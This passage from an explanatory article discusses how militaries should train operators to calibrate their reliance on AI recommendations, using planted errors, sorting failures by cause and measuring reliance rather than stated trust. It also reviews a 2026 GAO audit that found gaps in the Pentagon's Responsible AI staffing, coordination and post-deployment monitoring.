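Instructors also have to decide how often the machine should fail during training. At a realistic rate of one error in 500 recommendations, a trainee could finish the course without seeing one. If the machine fails in three cases out of ten, trainees may leave thinking it is much less reliable than it is. A better course would sort failures by cause, which the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not do. Trainees would then learn that a classifier is nearly always right over open sea and often wrong under jamming.

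General education about AI has less evidence behind it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's CSET, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that troops need to become "AI literate" so that they understand a system's limits and recognise when not to delegate a decision to it. That is a sensible goal, but the West Point results don't show that AI courses achieve it, and Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that a little knowledge may increase reliance. Teaching people about the weaknesses of the specific system they will use looks more promising. Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a control task. Yet when Dzindolet's team explained why its detector might err, participants relied on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

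Instructors therefore need to test what trainees do with right and wrong recommendations, because a questionnaire after the course won't be enough. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that lower reported trust did not reliably lead to a matching change in reliance. Only one study deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and in that study trust fell more than reliance. Six non-military studies can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a course could make soldiers say they are more sceptical while they go on accepting the same recommendations.

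### Who would do the work

Someone has to write the failure scenarios, record outcomes and update the lessons when the software changes. The Pentagon leaves most of this to the services, but its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets policy and provides guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026. The report describes "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials also expect this approach to speed up adoption by reducing people's hesitancy. A 2022 plan divided the Responsible AI work into 64 efforts.

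The audit found that 29 of the 64 were unfinished as of April 2026, Military Times reports. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

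In February, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO, or 126 for each person then in the division. That ratio exaggerates the problem because the division advises projects and does not run them. A battle manager in Las Vegas may also be well trained even if a post in Washington is empty. But a small service office that wants help designing a test of human reliance has few people to ask, even though the Pentagon also has a centre for measuring trust.

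Officials on three of the ten projects GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after units received it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a fielded system, its operators won't have a record of outcomes to learn from, and instructors won't know which failures to rehearse.

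The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce and set a timeline, and the department agreed only in part. GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department to act. Even a complete list of that workforce might leave out the soldiers and battle managers who use AI without building or buying it, and they are the ones who need the failure training.

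The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets new deadlines for developing AI and requires metrics of how new tools affect the mission. Commanders could include in those metrics the share of planted errors that crews catch and the share of good recommendations they reject. If they measure only the time saved, a crew that approves every recommendation will score best.
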